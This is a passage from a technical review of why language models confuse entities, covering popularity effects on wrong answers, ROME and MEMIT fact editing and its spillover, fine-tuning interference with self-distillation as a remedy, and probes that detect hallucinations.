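$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $P_c$ come from fitting the results. Doubling the ratio always adds the same amount to $R$, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. $R$ rose in the same way with relative length and with the size of the model. The curves fitted to random tokens also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on the English facts, with an average relative error of 8.0%. (Predicting 46% when the true rate is 50% would be an error of that size.)

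This is good evidence that a common answer can override the words that set a rare question apart. It is weaker evidence about famous entities, because $P$ counts how many examples share an answer, not how often the training data mention an entity. None of the five Dubai events is well known, and a model that puts the sixth in Dubai may have learned only that this kind of question usually has that answer. Another of the paper's examples is closer to conflation. DeepSeek-V3 attributed *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

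The results partly fit the earlier calculation for a linear memory, if shared wording increases key overlap and repetition increases storage strength. But limited storage capacity is an unlikely cause, because the random-token data contained only 11,800 sequences and the larger models showed more overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that larger models generalise too readily from the common pattern. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) follows up by tracing the competing pathways through a model's attention heads.

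### Making the model use the neglected word

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time to find any that the model is neglecting. If removing "singer" hardly changes the predictions, the model probably wasn't using it. The method then scores each possible next token $y$ by comparing the full prompt $X$ with the shortened prompt $X'$:

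$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Kim" has a probability of 30% when "singer" is in the prompt and 40% when it isn't, while the first token of a real singer's name rises from 0.5% to 5% when "singer" is added. "Kim" scores −0.3 and the singer's token scores 2.3, so the model now names the singer. A cut-off excludes tokens that were very unlikely to begin with.

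The largest gain was on the random-token test, where Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. Llama 2 7B improved from 28.8% to 41.9% at completing proverbs with an unusual ending requested in the prompt. It also improved from 8.5% to 26.8% at answering from documents in which the researchers had replaced the true answer. Other gains were smaller, the smallest being 5.5 percentage points, and accuracy on two general tests fell by less than 2 points. The proverb and document tests measure whether a model follows its prompt rather than its memory, so only some of these gains concern confusion between stored facts.

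### Are wrong answers usually more popular?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked at real entities and compared models' wrong answers with the right ones. They asked who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Their measure of popularity was the number of language editions of Wikipedia that have a page on the entity. In about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the subject, its answer was more popular than the right one. (ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5.)

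That range means little without a base rate. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, the wrong answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The rate would be higher when the right answer is obscure, and models miss those answers more often. For example, if the right answer is more popular than only a quarter of the pool, a random alternative will be more popular 75% of the time. A useful base rate would therefore come from plausible wrong answers to each question, such as other directors who worked in the same country and decade.

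| ChatGPT's results | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 71.9% | 35.0% |
| Median popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

The results also differ a lot between the three subjects. ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically much less popular than the right ones. Only the birthplaces were strongly skewed towards popular answers, and this may reflect sensible guessing, since big cities produce more basketball players than small towns. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different answers. A model that guesses "Chicago" for a player hasn't necessarily confused him with anyone.

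### How recall depends on size and frequency

A model could also fail on obscure entities because it never learned enough about them, even if nothing famous gets in the way. *Predictable Confabulations* measured this by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system checked whether the references were real, and another model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references followed this curve:

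$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} N + 0.46 \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve explains about 60% of the variation in quality; model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. By these figures, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many papers.

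The researchers explain the curve by supposing that repeating a fact strengthens its signal and that extra parameters reduce the noise from overlapping facts. They call this account "superposition-inspired" and say it is not a derivation. Their data fit the curve but don't rule out other curves. $S$ is also an imperfect measure of repetition, because a topic with more papers has more separate facts to learn.

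The papers that larger models recalled correctly were more obscure, with a median of 806 citations for Llama 3.1 405B and 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that common knowledge overshadows rare knowledge more in larger models. The studies measured different things, but for real facts, evidence from models trained on ordinary text should count for more than results from random tokens.

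Some of the smallest models' errors look like famous works displacing obscure ones, though the study doesn't test this. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same well-known book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in every topic.

Frequency doesn't predict every kind of error. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models match medical terms to standard codes. How often models hallucinated a concept's code was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with how common the concept was in hospital records.

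### Famous rivals in Scientist QA

Scientist QA, the test that makes models choose between two similar scientists, allows a more direct check because the wrong candidate is known in advance. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by averaging three rescaled measures of their Wikipedia page, namely its views, length and number of external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions. All eight configurations made fewer errors on those questions, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have led to more.

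| Model | Reasoning | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 17.40% | 34.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 4.57% | 8.83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 34.69% | 41.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 8.92% | 13.16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 1.84% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 2.45% | 4.24% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 9.48% | 15.37% |
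| GPT-5.2 | high | 8.20% | 13.52% |

The wrong candidate was more famous in 1,793 questions, and GPT-5.2 with more reasoning got about 147 of them wrong (8.20%). It got about 153 of the other 1,132 wrong (13.52%). So it chose the more famous scientist in 49% of its 300 errors. If fame made no difference, that share would have been 61.3%, or about 184 errors. The 49% falls within Ni and colleagues' range of 40% to 70%, and without the base rate it might look like a pull towards fame.

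Models also didn't fall back on the famous name when they lacked information. When a model could recall only one of the two facts needed to decide a question, it chose the more famous scientist 45% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the more famous scientist on 46% of these questions and answered 63% of them correctly. A model with the same accuracy and no preference for famous names would have chosen the more famous scientist about 47% of the time, assuming the less famous one was the right answer as often as in the whole test.

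The two groups in these comparisons contain different questions, which may differ in more than fame. Wikipedia is also an imperfect guide to models' training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgements of an entity's popularity matched its frequency in the training data more closely than they matched its Wikipedia page views. Still, a strong general preference for famous names should have shown up in at least one of the eight configurations.

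### Fame of an entity or frequency of a link?

Hu and colleagues conclude that what misleads models is a strong link between a particular entity and a particular attribute, such as Einstein and relativity. In their theory, the weight of such a link is a product:

$$\pi(\text{entity}, \text{attribute}) = \pi(\text{entity}) \times \pi(\text{attribute} \mid \text{entity})$$

How often the training text links an entity to an attribute depends on how often it mentions the entity and what share of those mentions involve the attribute. Suppose a famous physicist has 100,000 mentions, 0.1% of which concern a certain university, while a lesser-known colleague has 2,000 mentions, 20% of which do. The text then links the colleague to the university four times as often as it links the physicist (400 mentions against 100).

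Ni and colleagues' results give this idea some support. For songs, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the song and its performer appeared together in Wikipedia (partial correlations of 0.21 to 0.39) than with the performer's popularity (−0.03 to 0.19). Films showed a similar pattern, but for birthplaces, accuracy correlated more strongly with the city's popularity in two of the three models.

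However, frequent links explain models' correct answers better than their wrong ones. In the five open models, the wrong answer appeared with the film or song more often than the right one did in only 5% to 16% of errors. For ChatGPT, the figure was roughly 20% to 40% across the three subjects. A stronger link to the question therefore doesn't explain most of these errors, at least when links are measured in Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how frequent the links were, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

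### Free answers and fixed choices

The format of the question could also matter. Scientist QA puts both names in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall the obscure one. In an open question, the model has to produce the name itself, and a famous name may come up first. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that frontier models had stored nearly all the tested facts but often failed to recall them. Naming the obscure candidate might make recall easier.

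But fame can also influence choices among fixed options. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer the same and changed only the three wrong options, which is a better control than Scientist QA has. The table shows accuracy on one of their four question sets.

| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more popular | Wrong options all less popular |
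|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered the two stronger models' scores by 6 to 7 points but made almost no difference to the small models. Abdallah and colleagues also report that when five small models missed questions they could answer without options, they chose an option more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time. Every wrong option in this condition was more popular by design, so this figure isn't evidence that the models prefer popular options. The researchers acknowledge that a famous option can be easier to eliminate if it has little to do with the question, which may have hidden some of popularity's effect on the small models.

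Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found a small preference for popular entities in questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The more popular entity was the right answer to half the questions, and models with 1 to 32 billion parameters were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer those correctly as the rest. The order of the two names had a larger effect. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the equivalent ratio in Scientist QA is 0.94 (86.48% divided by 91.80%), so it did better when the less popular entity was right.

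Fame is a reasonable clue in Lehmann and colleagues' questions, because long rivers and tall mountains tend to be well known. It helps much less in deciding which of two physicists never won a Nobel Prize. The results may therefore differ because of what the questions ask as well as their format.

### Ruling out someone well known

In Scientist QA, recalling the fact that rules out the wrong candidate helps a model more than recalling the fact about the right answer. Models are probably more likely to know that a famous scientist won a certain prize than that an obscure one did. A famous wrong candidate would then be easier to reject, even if models are somewhat drawn to famous names. In line with this, GPT-5.2 with more reasoning got 5.11% of questions wrong when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame, compared with 10.87% of the rest.

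Recalling more facts about famous entities doesn't reduce errors in every task, though. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about the least popular entities and 47% of those about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose.

Hu and colleagues don't report whether models recalled the deciding fact more often for famous rivals. Such better knowledge might explain why famous rivals cause fewer errors. They could test this by comparing only the questions where a model gave both facts correctly when asked separately. If the explanation is right, the difference in errors between famous and obscure rivals should shrink or disappear. If the difference reverses, fame does attract wrong answers, and the models' better knowledge of famous scientists was hiding the effect.

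## Does editing one fact show which entities will be confused?

The evidence so far doesn't show that editing one fact reveals which entities a model will confuse. A *knowledge edit* changes a model's weights to alter one stored fact, and *spillover* is any unintended change to other facts. If an edit to Slovenia's capital also changed the model's answer for Slovakia, the two facts would depend on some of the same weights. But the unedited model can still recall both facts correctly from those weights, so spillover doesn't mean that it confuses the two countries.

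### How a rank-one edit works

Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, also devised an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer as a linear memory. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the Space Needle's key. The researchers put 50 short random texts in front of the name, recorded the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name, and took the average.
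2. Find a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns the new value for this key and disturbs the output for other keys as little as possible.

If $k_A$ is the key of the entity being edited, the last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_A)\,(C^{-1}k_A)^{\top}}{k_A^{\top} C^{-1} k_A}$$

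Here $W$ is the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ is the new one. The difference $v_* - Wk_A$ is the change the edit must make to the layer's output for the Space Needle. The matrix $C$ measures how strongly keys from a sample of Wikipedia text point in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the edit depend more on what is unusual about the Space Needle's key and less on what it shares with most keys.

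### How much of an edit reaches another entity

The formula also gives the spillover. For another entity $B$, the layer's output changes by

$$\hat{W}k_B - Wk_B = \phi\,(v_* - Wk_A), \qquad \phi = \frac{k_A^{\top} C^{-1} k_B}{k_A^{\top} C^{-1} k_A}$$

So the edit moves $B$'s output along the same line as $A$'s, but $\phi$ times as far. The fraction $\phi$ is the overlap between the two keys, adjusted by $C$, divided by the edited key's overlap with itself. At $\phi = 0$ the edit doesn't affect $B$, and at $\phi = 1$ it affects $B$ as much as it affects $A$.

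Suppose each key is a pair of numbers, $(3, 2)$ for Slovenia and $(3, 0)$ for Slovakia. In ordinary text, let the square of the first number average 9 and the square of the second average 1, with the two numbers uncorrelated. The adjusted overlap of the two keys is then $3 \times 3/9 + 2 \times 0/1 = 1$. Similarly, Slovenia's key has an adjusted overlap of 5 with itself, and Slovakia's key has an adjusted overlap of 1 with itself.

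| Country edited | Other country | Share of the edit that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Slovakia | 1/5 = 20% |
| Slovakia | Slovenia | 1/1 = 100% |

The effect is lopsided because Slovakia's key contains nothing distinctive in this example, so an edit to it can only use the direction that both countries share. If an edit to Slovenia raises the score of "Vienna" by 10 points, it raises Slovakia's score for "Vienna" by about 2. Bratislava would survive that if it led by 5 points. The same edit to Slovakia would add the full 10 points to Slovenia's score for "Vienna", which would defeat Ljubljana if its lead were also 5. (This assumes that later layers pass the change on unaltered.)

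The amount of spillover also depends on how the weights change. An ordinary training step doesn't adjust for $C$, so its spillover depends on the plain overlap of the keys. Training the model on a new fact about Slovenia would then move Slovakia's output by $9/13$, or 69%, of the change to Slovenia's, compared with 20% for ROME. Because spillover depends partly on the editing method, it is an imperfect measure of how the model separates entities.

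Two people with the same name are an extreme case. ROME calculates a key from the name and some random text, so everyone named Michael Jordan gets the same key. An edit meant for one of them would normally change what the model says about the others too, unless the surrounding text made their keys differ.

### What neighbourhood tests measure

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert into a model. One is that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. To measure spillover, they also queried the edited model about "neighbours", other entities that share the original answer. Montesquieu's mother tongue was also French, so the edited model should still assign "French" a higher probability than "English" for him.

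GPT-J passed 83.0% of these checks before any edit and 78.9% after a ROME edit. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one layer on the new statement without any constraint, it passed only 10.3%, so it had learned to give the new answer for almost everyone. In another example, they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2. Two rival methods also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, but ROME did not.

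These neighbours are a poor guide to which entities a model will confuse, because they don't need to have similar names or lives. Few people would mix up Darrieux and Montesquieu, for example. A fact with a unique answer has no neighbours by this definition. No other country has Bratislava as its capital, so the test can't show whether editing Slovakia's capital also changes the model's answer for Slovenia.

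The test also misses some of the damage. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the test's questions about neighbours never mention the edited entity. In their version, CounterFact+, the prompt states the edited fact about Darrieux before the question about Montesquieu. The table shows how often GPT-J still gave the right answer the higher probability. MEMIT is a later version of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

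| Editing method | Original test | Edited fact stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Even the unedited model did worse on the new version, probably because the word "English" in the prompt makes that answer more likely. But the model edited with ROME scored 30 points below the unedited one, compared with 4 points below on the original test. The original test covers only two answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the probabilities of every possible next word. By this measure, the ROME edit changed the model's predictions about five times as much when the prompt mentioned the edited fact.

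This extra damage can occur without similar keys. In one of their examples, a small GPT-2 model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome. If the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", even though Obama and the Louvre have little in common. The edit probably wrote such a strong signal for "Rome" at the word "Louvre" that attention carried it to the end of the prompt. If so, the failure arose in retrieval, and we can learn little from it about how the model stores facts about Obama.

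In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for spillover across a network of about 30,000 facts. They linked facts with similar embeddings and concluded that an edit mostly affects facts similar to the edited one. But their results are mixed. After 50 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text) changed by 981 for facts directly linked to an edited one and by 995 for facts with no link to one. Meng and colleagues designed ROME for one edit at a time, so 50 edits may have damaged the model as a whole. With MEMIT, which can handle many edits, the changes were small for both similar and dissimilar facts.

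### Facts with similar gradients

Some changes to other facts are desirable. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for example, the benchmark RippleEdits expects the model to say that he speaks Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, asked what determines whether such changes happen. For two facts $x$ and $y$, each with a question $q$ and an answer $a$, they calculated

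$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta P$ lists, for every weight, how much the probability of an answer would change if that weight changed slightly. Two facts have similar gradients if the same small changes to the weights make both answers more likely.

Gradient similarity correlated at up to 0.85 with how well an edit also updated the related fact. The results formed two clusters, apparently of successful and failed edits, which may have raised the correlation. More importantly for predicting conflation, the correlation applies only to facts that should change. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on two tasks where the other facts should have stayed the same. Giving one entity another's attribute is an unwanted change, so we can't infer from the 0.85 correlation how well gradient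 similarity would predict it.

A short calculation shows how gradient similarity relates to key overlap. For a single weight matrix that acts at one token, the gradient for a fact is the product $g k^{\top}$, where $k$ is the entity's key and $g$ is the change in output that would favour the answer. The similarity of two facts is then

$$\cos(g_x k_x^{\top},\, g_y k_y^{\top}) = \cos(g_x, g_y)\,\cos(k_x, k_y)$$

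If the keys have a similarity of 0.8 and the outputs 0.5, the gradients have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Two entities can have very similar keys but fairly different gradients if their answers require different outputs. This calculation applies to only one part of the measure, because gradients cover the whole model.

The failures that Qin and colleagues describe mostly mix up the attributes of one entity rather than confuse two entities. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients. Some models also gave "Syria" as his language, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

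### Two edits to one entity

ROME and MEMIT work less well when they change two facts about the same entity. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a test from 4,503 entities, each with at least three facts to edit. They made a series of edits and checked whether the first one still held at the end. It held up much worse when the last edit was about the same entity.

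In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about one entity had a cosine similarity close to 1, because the methods calculate the key from the name and ignore the relation. The fraction $\phi$ in the spillover formula is then also close to 1, so the second edit replaces nearly all of the output that the first one set. Fine-tuning and other methods that don't use these keys had this problem much less, but they were generally worse at editing.

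In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with facts that have several right answers. For example, the Roman Empire covered parts of Europe and Asia, and an edit that changes "Europe" to "Africa" may also overwrite "Asia". They propose editing the whole set of answers together.

If a key identifies the entity rather than a particular fact about it, an edit to any fact about one entity should carry over to another entity with a nearly identical key. Duan and colleagues compared edits to one entity with edits to different entities, but didn't look specifically at pairs that a model might confuse.

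### When an edit distorts a whole group

An edit can also rearrange the vectors of many entities at once. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three rings, each in a different order, and the model learned facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another. The entities' vectors in the trained model also formed rings.

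To measure how much an edit distorted this arrangement, the researchers compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after it:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

Each $D$ is a table of distances, and $R$ is zero if no distance changes. When the researchers corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly, its accuracy on other facts fell by about 22 percentage points on average. The loss was greater where $R$ was greater ($r^2 = 0.905$).

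They then replaced correct answers with wrong ones from nearby or further away on the ring. Moving the answer by one place lowered accuracy by about 2 points on a ring that the edit didn't concern. Moving it by two places lowered accuracy by 67 points, and moving it by three or four lowered it by about 75. The distortion increased more than tenfold when the move went from one place to two.

This experiment varies the size of the edit, $v_* - Wk_A$ in the spillover formula, rather than the overlap that determines which other entities the edit reaches. It is good evidence that larger edits do more damage. But the losses are so large that the damage evidently extended far beyond the edited entity's closest neighbours, so it couldn't have identified a few pairs that the model was likely to confuse.

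Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model, Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. As the false answers went from one to three months off, the ring became more distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning test. The results don't show which months the unedited model might mix up, because the edits covered all twelve.

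### Learning new facts about realistic names

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* comes closer to showing that similarity between entities determines the damage. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had learned before fine-tuning first rose to 93%, as it got used to the question format, and then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

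To find out which new facts lower accuracy on old ones, the researchers assigned countries to the invented places described earlier, which had either realistic names such as "Bergadena" or random identifiers. The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. A million new facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. A shortage of storage space would have caused similar losses with either kind of name.

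The country in the new fact made little difference. With invented names or random labels in place of the real countries, the drop was still 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and about 4 points for random identifiers.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's last-layer representations of each kind were to those of real cities. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 new facts for each kind of name.

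| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage follows the same order as the similarity. Since the researchers measured similarity first, fine-tuning can't have created it.

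They explain the result with an associative memory like the one described earlier. For many new facts, it gives

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the old entity's key and that of new entity $j$, $m$ is the margin by which the old answer leads its closest rival, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Since $g$ is decreasing, a model is more likely to forget an old fact if it learns many facts about similar entities, and less likely if the old fact has a large margin.

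The last part is consistent with another of the study's results. Accuracy fell by about 21 points for facts that the model got right only with some prompts, compared with 13 for facts it reliably got right.

However, the similarities in the table can't be the overlaps in the formula. If they were, a million random identifiers would give an $S$ of at least $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000, while $S$ for 10,000 realistic names can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. The overlap that matters must be much smaller for random identifiers than their last-layer similarity. The researchers say their account predicts the order of the damage but not its size.

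This result doesn't yet show which entities a model will confuse, for two reasons. The study compared four groups of names, not individual pairs, so it doesn't show that the new names closest to Milan do the most damage to facts about Milan. The realistic names also reuse tokens from real ones, and the damage may come from these shared tokens rather than from similar meanings. That would matter for Slovakia and Slovenia, but less for Einstein and Witten, who have similar biographies but very different names.

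Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have merged the familiar places with the new ones, either. In a middle layer, the vectors of familiar places changed direction by about 11% when the model learned realistic names and by about 5% when it learned random identifiers, but on average they moved away from the vectors of the new places. A model could therefore start placing Milan in Greece without treating Milan and Bergadena as the same city.

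### How to limit the damage

The study's remedy is *self-distillation*. The researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on facts it had already learned and saved a copy. They then trained it on the new facts, with a penalty when its predictions differed from the copy's. The table compares this method with others on the 8,000 new facts from the main experiments.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
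|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training only the attention weights | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Restricting weight changes (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention weights protects the old facts because the model hardly learns the new ones. This is useful for teaching it a format or style. LoRA, which limits weight changes to a small number of directions, did best among the methods that restrict the weights, but it prevented much less of the damage than self-distillation.

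Applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. The important thing seems to be preserving the balance between the right answer and plausible wrong ones, which is where we would expect interference to cause errors.

Self-distillation also helped with more ordinary training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 instruction-following examples, its accuracy on old facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with the standard method and by 1.7 points with self-distillation. The model followed instructions about equally well either way.

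### Does an edit reveal where a fact is stored?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that edits can also work outside the layers where the model stores the fact, which makes it harder to use spillover to study conflation. They used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then tried to change each fact by editing different layers with ROME.

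ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful when tracing found more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13).

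Nearly every edit succeeded, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. Apparently, an edit can override a fact from a layer that contributes little to recalling it. If so, spillover from an edit at layer 6 shows which entities have overlapping keys at that layer, even if the model recalls the fact mainly from other layers, where different entities might overlap.

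Hochman and colleagues found that models build up a fact over several layers and often have alternative paths to it. They suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in processing the entity's name, even if the fact isn't stored there. If so, spillover could still reveal something about normal recall, because the edit would alter a step the model already uses.

They didn't test this explanation by editing facts, and it explains early edits better than late ones. The two models they studied had usually finished processing the name by about layer 5 or 8, yet Hase and colleagues could edit facts as late as layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. GPT-J may work differently, or a late edit may succeed by adding a strong new signal for attention to pick up, as seems to have happened with the Louvre.

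### Spillover without confusion, and confusion without spillover

A model can recall two facts perfectly and still have large spillover between them when one is edited. As shown earlier, a linear memory can return exactly the right capital for both Slovakia and Slovenia even if their keys have an overlap of 0.8. If an ordinary training step then changes Slovakia's capital, Slovenia's output moves by 80% as much.

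Models can also confuse entities in ways that editing a single fact wouldn't reveal. Many of the errors in Scientist QA came from models that had learned both relevant facts, and some of these errors probably arose when the model compared the two scientists.

Even a correlation between spillover and confusion could be misleading. Changing the weights easily disturbs facts with small margins, and a model is probably also more likely to get those facts wrong without any edit. Obscure entities might therefore show high spillover and high confusion whether or not their keys overlap with those of a particular rival.

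None of the studies above measured spillover and ordinary confusion on the same pairs of entities. Researchers could do this on an open model with pairs from Scientist QA. They could edit a fact about Witten, for example, and measure how much the model's answers about Einstein change. They would need to compare that change with the change for a scientist whose facts the model recalls equally well but who had a very different career. Spillover would predict confusion if the answers about Einstein changed more than those about the other scientist, and if the unedited model more often mixed up the pairs with more spillover.

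## Can probes predict which entities will be confused?

Probes can detect some kinds of error and estimate how much a model knows about an entity. No published study appears to show that they can predict which two entities a model will confuse. These are three different tasks:

- *Detecting an error* means judging whether an answer that the model has already given is wrong.
- *Estimating knowledge* means judging, from the vector at an entity's name, how many questions about that entity the model would get right.
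- *Predicting a confusion* means picking out Slovakia and Slovenia as a risky pair before asking the model about either.

A detector that catches factual errors doesn't necessarily identify which entities were confused. It might correctly flag "the capital of Slovakia is Ljubljana" as an error without indicating that Slovenia was involved.

### Detecting errors after the model answers

How well a detector works depends on how the model arrived at the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides wrong answers by how strongly they depend on the *subject*, the entity that the question is about. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

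$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each next token $y$ before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average. The divergence is zero if blocking the name doesn't change the probabilities. A wrong answer counts as an *associated hallucination* if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

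The researchers trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC for Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
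| The person's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The detectors caught unassociated errors well but were often close to guessing on associated ones. The best detector for Mistral scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

Popularity explains much of this gap. For the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% for the most popular. A detector can therefore catch many unassociated errors just by picking up that the model has learned little about the person, but this doesn't help when the model has learned a lot about the person and still gives the wrong answer.

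Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers defined the two groups. They sorted the errors by attention to the name, so unassociated errors should be easier to catch with a detector based on attention. The threshold is fairly high. Because it is an average, some correct answers must fall below it too, and some "unassociated" errors may still depend partly on the name.

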